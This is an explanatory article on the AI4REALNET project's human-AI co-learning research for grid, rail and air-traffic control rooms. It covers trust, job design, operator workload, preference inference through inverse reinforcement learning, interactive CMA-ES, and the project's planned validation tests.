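Mussi and colleagues expect trust to rise or fall with experience, and want operators to explore the AI's limits instead of reading about them. This should work well for failures common enough to find. Rare failures are harder, since a hundred trials would probably not reveal a fault that appears once in ten thousand cases. Exploration would need to include deliberately difficult scenarios, or it could teach operators to trust the AI too much.

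The philosopher Mark Ryan (*In AI We Trust*, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that calling it trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. The framework defines trustworthiness as compliance with ethical requirements, which partly meets this concern because developers remain accountable for fulfilling them. But compliance alone does not produce appropriate trust, because an operator can still rely too much on a system that meets every requirement.

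### A role worth having

An operator who spends the day approving suggestions may lose interest in examining them. The project draws on the Job Characteristics Model by the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham, which holds that people are motivated at work when they find it meaningful, feel responsible for its outcome and know the results. In the position paper, Mussi and colleagues compare an operator without feedback to a long jumper who never learns how far they jumped. They add that people feel responsible only for outcomes they have influenced, so a formal duty to approve the AI's plans is not enough to make operators feel responsible for them.

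Recent experiments suggest that motivation is a concern. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online studies with 3,562 participants. Generative AI improved performance but reduced intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake. The tasks included writing Facebook posts, brainstorming and drafting emails, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. Controlling trains is very different, so the result points to a possible risk in control rooms but doesn't show what would happen there.

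In *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler turn the Job Characteristics Model into qualitative criteria for assessing AI-supported work. Zinsli and colleagues add criteria for knowledge and learning. They insist that designers settle the human's role before designing the interface, because a good interface cannot make up for a role that no person could perform. Designers first observe how people actually do the task, then list possible AI functions, work out how each would change the human's part, and rate whether people would still use their knowledge and gain experience. If the rating is poor, the designers change the functions and try again.

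Their worked example also shows a drawback of this approach. A fictitious heating company wants AI because preparing quotations takes too long and employees cannot use the huge volume of past project data. The designers consider automating the data analysis, but find that employees would lose the understanding they need to plan heating systems. In the final design, the AI supplies evidence about the employees' plans and does not help with the data analysis. This protects their expertise but leaves much of the original problem unsolved. A grid operator with too much data could face the same choice.

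### Cognitive load and the single screen

Control rooms have gradually added screens and applications as networks became more complicated. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators at the French grid company RTE who supervise dozens of screens and must decide which alarms belong together and which matter most. They enter much of the data for their simulations by hand. The tools analyse each moment separately, so operators must also work out how an action now will affect the grid later. They also have to deal with the uncertainty that renewable energy adds and coordinate with neighbouring control rooms.

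Marot and colleagues consider this manageable with up to about ten applications. They expect the amount of data to grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and propose a single interface, called "hypervision", that groups related information into tasks instead of displaying every alarm. A task for an overloaded line would include the cause, the priority, the time left to act, the people involved, and possible actions with their expected effects. Operators can pause a task, pass it to a colleague, change its priority or create a new one.

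Hypervision reduces the effort of searching, but it can also lead to new errors of omission, because a busy operator may never see a problem that the software rates as minor and puts at the bottom of the list. Being able to change priorities is therefore an important safeguard. Access to the underlying measurements would also let operators check what the software has filtered out.

CORDIS reports that the project has built a hypervision tool with AI recommendations, visualisations of the situation and performance indicators. An earlier prototype has four panels, which show context, a timeline, alerts and recommendations. Both bring information together but still give recommendations a central place. The psychologists' other forms of support would require more functions, such as a way for operators to test their own plans.

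Mussi and colleagues also propose that AI should respond to the operator's condition. Researchers already estimate stress and mental workload from reaction times, questionnaires and signals such as heart-rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats). Most use these estimates only to study the operator. The project's researchers want to "close the loop" by feeding the estimates back to the AI, which could show less information or simplify its interaction when an operator appears overloaded.

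In the iScience article, Mussi and colleagues suggest that the software could simplify the display without the operator consciously noticing. That is hard to reconcile with the position paper's view that people need transparent, predictable systems that they can influence. An operator may want more detail in a crisis, just when the software hides it. A visible prompt offering a simpler display would let the operator choose.

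Mussi and colleagues do not raise privacy when they make this proposal, although heart data can reveal a person's health, and an employer could use records of stress to assess staff. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines say that general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify for the exception. A narrower system for preventing accidents might have a stronger case, but the project would need to show that it qualifies before using it in a control room.

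### When there is no time to explore

Proposing hypotheses, testing them and reflecting on the results takes time. An operator with five minutes to prevent a line from disconnecting may have time to check only one remedy. In the position paper, Mussi and colleagues suggest that explanation may suit real-time decisions, while exploration may be better for learning.

This division is sensible, but operators in an emergency would depend on the form of support the project considers insufficient. The reply works only if they have already learned enough to judge a brief explanation quickly. Research on expertise makes this plausible, since experienced people can recognise in seconds a pattern they once had to work out slowly. For example, an operator who discovered during a quiet shift that the AI misjudges storms knows what to check when the next storm arrives.

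Operators can also do some of the work before an emergency. If a forecast shows a possible overload two hours ahead, they can compare remedies then and keep one ready. Marot and colleagues recommend that during an emergency an assistant interrupt less often, use fewer words and be easy to dismiss. None of this helps with a sudden problem of a kind the operator has never explored. Operators who already struggle to keep up with their screens will not explore much unless their employers set aside time for it.

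## How operators and AI agents learn from each other

The AI4REALNET project aims for co-learning, in which operators and AI systems exchange feedback and both change over time to improve their joint performance. An operator who explores an AI system's limits during quiet shifts gets better at working with it, even if the system doesn't change. In co-learning, the system also improves through this contact.

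### What counts as co-learning

In the position paper, Mussi and colleagues draw on several earlier definitions, which together set four conditions:

- Human and AI give each other feedback.
- Both change their behaviour over time.
- They have an explicit goal of learning from each other so that the team performs better.
- The AI can perceive and act by itself and has its own role in the team.

These conditions exclude some arrangements that look similar. If engineers train a grid assistant on a thousand ratings from operators and then install it, the AI changes only before it goes into service, and the operators learn nothing in return. With a training simulator, the operator improves but the simulator stays the same. A dispatcher and an AI who resolve train conflicts together every day make joint decisions, but they are not co-learning if they handle next month's conflicts exactly as they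 handled this month's.

A harder case is an assistant that retrains every week on the suggestions operators accepted, while the operators gradually get used to it. Both sides change, but nobody has set out to make the operators better at their work, and they may only get faster at clicking. Hamouche and colleagues expect operators to learn incidentally at best from AI that only solves problems, and to lose skill at worst. The air traffic use case comes close to this, since the AI that Mussi and colleagues describe in the iScience article learns from logged interactions with supervisors. For this to be co-learning, the supervisors would also need something to learn from.

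The requirement that the AI can act by itself fits the framework poorly, because Leyli-abadi and colleagues allow for co-learning with an AI that only gives advice. Such an AI could still have its own role, such as checking every new forecast, so reading the requirement strictly seems unnecessary.

Evidence about such teams was thin when the position paper appeared in 2024. Most experiments used agents that did not learn, or a hidden person playing the AI. Mussi and colleagues report from this work that heavy message loads make it harder for people to use what their teammates tell them, and that people differ widely in how much AI help they tolerate. Both findings point to risks for co-learning, which adds feedback to an already busy job.

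### An agent with six models

The position paper takes its design for a co-learning agent from *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-Learning* (van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2019). The agent has six models, which it keeps refining. The railway examples in the table are made up.

| Model | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | The team's shared vocabulary | "Minor delay" means less than three minutes |
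| Team | Roles, hierarchy and work agreements | The AI may change platforms but must ask before cancelling a train |
| Task | How states, actions and outcomes are related | Holding train A delays trains B and C |
| Self | The agent's own goals, abilities and intentions | Its forecasts for freight trains are often wrong |
| Theory of mind | The goals, abilities and state of other team members | The dispatcher tries to save bus connections and is busy with a failed signal |
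| Communication | How to exchange information with the others | Send one line now and the details later |

The dispatcher uses the interface to set the team and taxonomy models, which shape how the agent communicates. The agent updates its theory of mind from what the dispatcher tells it and what it sees them do. Its self-model and theory of mind feed into the task model, which interacts directly with the railway. The dispatcher can also act on the railway without going through the agent.

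Suppose the agent recommends diverting trains around a broken-down freight train. Because the dispatcher is busy, the agent keeps the recommendation to one line, with a warning that its freight forecasts are unreliable. The dispatcher rejects the diversion because the other track has a temporary speed limit. The agent can then correct its task model, and the dispatcher has learned that the agent lacked information about the limit.

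Van den Bosch and colleagues consider the agent's reports about itself particularly important. People can often tell from a colleague's behaviour that the colleague is unsure, but software gives no such cues.

Mussi and colleagues call the design "merely descriptive" and say it has no concrete implementation plan. They deliberately left the technology for the project to work out. This leaves a large gap, because the theory of mind is supposed to cover an operator's values, intentions and even personality, and the design does not explain how the agent would discover that it had misjudged them.

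The project has since reported narrower methods. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists adjustable autonomy, inverse reinforcement learning and interactive evolutionary optimisation. The last two could help an AI learn what operators want, which is one part of its theory of mind.

### Inferring an operator's priorities

A reward for running a power grid is hard to write down because it must balance overloads, costs, switching and other factors. Inverse reinforcement learning uses operators' past actions to infer a reward under which those actions make sense. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict the expert's action in each state. Unlike behavioural cloning, which only imitates the expert, inverse reinforcement learning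 produces a reward that can also score actions the expert never considered.

Let J(π, R) be the expected total reward of a policy π under a reward R, and let π_E be the operator's policy. The reward R explains the operator's behaviour if

max_π J(π, R) − J(π_E, R) ≤ ε,

which means that no policy would beat the operator's by more than a small margin ε.

Many rewards pass this test, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy equally good. More realistic rewards are ambiguous too. Suppose an operator wants low line loads and few switching steps, and considers each step as bad as c extra percentage points of load. They choose a plan with a load of 95% and 2 steps over one with 90% and 10 steps. This means 95 + 2c < 90 + 10c, so c is greater than 0.625. The next day they choose 90% with 6 steps over 98% with 2 steps, so c is less than 2.

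Every value in between is consistent with both choices, but different values can lead to different advice in new cases. If the options are 97% with 1 step and 93% with 5 steps, an AI that assumes c = 0.8 will recommend the 93% plan, and one that assumes c = 1.5 will recommend the 97% plan. The AI could look for such cases and ask the operator which plan they prefer. Answering would also make the operator think about a trade-off they usually make by habit.

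Several of the project's papers address this ambiguity. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli show that estimating the full set of rewards that fit is impractical when a problem has very many states. They propose grading each reward by how far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible under it. In the example above, c = 0.5 makes the operator's first choice 1 point worse than the alternative, while c = 0 makes it 5 points worse, so 0.5 is the better explanation. For problems with a certain linear structure, the amount of data their algorithm needs does not grow with the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extends the approach to imperfect experts and previously recorded data.

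Another of the papers, *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), presents a method for inferring how much a person dislikes risk. An algorithm that considers only averages may instead treat an operator as irrational for accepting higher costs to avoid a small chance of a blackout.

These are mainly theoretical results about idealised decision problems. They help establish what an AI could learn from demonstrations and how many it would need, but they do not show that it can infer the priorities of a working dispatcher, whose reasons may include an unlogged phone call.

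### Letting a supervisor steer a search

For airspace sectors, the project uses an interactive form of CMA-ES, short for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy. The supervisor doesn't have to demonstrate a good plan, only to recognise one. *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic design, describes the standard algorithm. With a human judge, it would work roughly like this:

1. The program draws a set of candidates from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. Each candidate is a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of points that define the sector boundaries.
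2. The supervisor ranks the candidates. In the standard version, a formula scores them.
3. The program keeps the better half and moves m towards them.
4. It changes C so that new candidates vary more in directions that have worked well, and adjusts the overall step size σ. Then it draws the next set.

When there are ten numbers to choose, the program by default considers ten candidate plans per round and keeps five. If the supervisor's five favourites all have a boundary further east, away from a busy crossing point, the boundary in the next ten plans will be further east on average.

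The method suits human judges because they only have to rank the candidate plans, not give each one a numerical score. However, *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that the candidates often look alike to people, which makes their rankings unreliable. The paper proposes a variant whose candidates are easier for people to tell apart.

A supervisor would still have to look at a hundred plans over ten rounds. That might be manageable when planning ahead, but not in an emergency. Software could reduce the work by showing the supervisor only the plans that don't overload a controller.

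CORDIS reports that the method offers transparency and control, but does not say how many supervisors tried it, how many rounds they needed or whether the plans were better. While comparing plans, supervisors may well discover preferences they had never put into words. This would be useful, but the algorithm works just as well without it.

### How operators learn

Hamouche and colleagues start with how operators learn. They say an AI that recommends solutions is like a maths teacher who simply tells students the answers. Their April 2026 paper gives designers a grid for finding AI functions that teach operators.

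One side of the grid lists four things operators should get better at. The first three are Endsley's levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant signs, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The fourth is decision-making. The other side lists the four phases of educational theorist David Kolb's cycle of learning from experience, in which people have a concrete experience, reflect on it, turn it into a general concept and test that concept by experiment. Hamouche and colleagues suggest AI functions for each of the sixteen combinations.

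Comprehension shows how the cycle works. Suppose a grid operator thinks that strong wind in the north always causes trouble in the eastern region.

- **Concrete experience:** on a windy afternoon, the AI displays how the current disruptions are connected and which regions depend on each other's capacity.
- **Reflection:** the AI marks where its interpretation differs from the operator's. It considers the east stable, while the operator has been treating it as a risk.
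- **Abstract conceptualisation:** the operator writes down a rule, "if the wind is strong in the north, reduce the flow through the east". The AI compares this with the pattern it has learned, in which the problem occurs only when a particular line is out of service.
- **Active experimentation:** the operator tests both interpretations on past windy days, sees which one fits better, and uses it on the next windy shift.

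Testing against past events is essential because the AI's rule could be the wrong one. Without testing, the operator would only replace their own belief with one they had to take on trust.

The definition of co-learning requires the operator and the AI to learn from each other in the same system, but the scheme covers only one direction. If the operator's rule fitted the past better, the AI would need to learn from it, and Hamouche and colleagues leave that to others. The papers on inverse reinforcement learning explain how an algorithm can learn from a person, but not what the person gets in return.

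### Mistakes, moving targets and frozen systems

An AI that learns from operators may also learn their mistakes. For example, a team might avoid switching in one substation because of a fault that engineers repaired years ago. An algorithm that assumes the team acts optimally would infer that switching there is undesirable and recommend that new colleagues avoid it. If they follow that recommendation, their choices would reinforce the error.

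Some methods can learn from imperfect experts. In the position paper, Mussi and colleagues describe Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which combines prior knowledge with noisy demonstrations but needs more computation. They also describe extensions of other methods that handle flawed data. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which CORDIS lists among the project's publications, Poiani, Curti and colleagues prove that weaker experts can even help. If the algorithm observes them alongside an optimal expert and knows roughly how much worse they are, it can rule out rewards under which they would look far worse than that. This method would probably not filter out the habit at the substation, because the whole team shares it.

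Co-learning also makes operators' preferences harder to infer, because operators are supposed to change as they learn. If a dispatcher stops holding regional trains, the AI has to work out whether the dispatcher's priorities have changed or the dispatcher has found a better way to pursue the same ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumes they follow a fixed policy. The paper develops methods for inferring the rewards of someone who is still learning, although asking the dispatcher would often be simpler.

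When the AI changes, an operator's understanding of it can become outdated. If an update improves its storm forecasts but makes it worse in heatwaves, an operator who has learned to distrust it in storms will check it at the wrong times. In the iScience article, Mussi and colleagues say operators must continuously update their mental models, which puts much of the burden on them. The self-model in van den Bosch's design could partly help, because the agent could report what has changed. But it can only report changes it has detected, so operators would also need a chance to practise with each new version.

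Continual learning also conflicts with how engineers approve safety-critical software. In ZHAW's *Improving the trustworthiness of critical systems with AI*, Ricardo Chavarriaga, a researcher on the project, explains that developers traditionally train, test and then freeze such systems. The project aims to build systems that adapt and improve over time. But test results apply only to the version tested, so they don't cover a system that has since changed through learning.

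A compromise would be to collect feedback during operation, retrain the AI elsewhere, and install the new version only after it has passed the same tests. Operators would wait weeks or months for their feedback to take effect, but they would have time to keep up with the changes. The CMA-ES search avoids much of the problem because it can start afresh for each planning task. It adapts to the supervisor during a session without any change to the program.

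The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after deployment. The resulting changes need no new conformity assessment if the provider defined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Developers must also limit feedback loops like the one in the substation example. Defining in advance what a system may learn is easier when it adjusts a few reward weights than when it updates a large neural network.

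### The test programme

AI4REALNET plans to test all this in two validation campaigns, described in deliverable D4.1, *Evaluation and test protocols*. CORDIS lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. In some of the technical tests, software agents imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the testers measure how well the AI recovers.

The human part includes protocols for assessing workload, trust and user experience while people work with InteractiveAI, the project's control-room interface. The project's GitHub page also lists a module that estimates stress and cognitive performance from physiological data. CORDIS mentions measures of co-learning and of long-term effects on people but does not specify them.

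Co-learning is harder to measure than workload because it can't be observed in a single session. A team may perform better after two months because the AI improved, the operators improved or the season was easier. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same simulated scenarios with teams in which both sides learn and teams in which the AI stays fixed. They could also have the operators solve some problems without the AI to check whether their own skill had improved or declined.

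The software was still under development in early 2026. In a February presentation, Bessa (2026, *AINETUS*) listed co-learning among the components of the project's power grid platform. The partners planned to integrate the components at RTE in April 2026 and to publish new releases in March and September 2026 and in March 2027, the project's final month.

A search in December 2026 found no results with operators from either campaign, and so no participant numbers or co-learning scores. The nearest published work is *User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool* (2025), a case study of GridOptions by Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues. They examined whether the tool is usable for operators, not whether operators and an AI make each other better.
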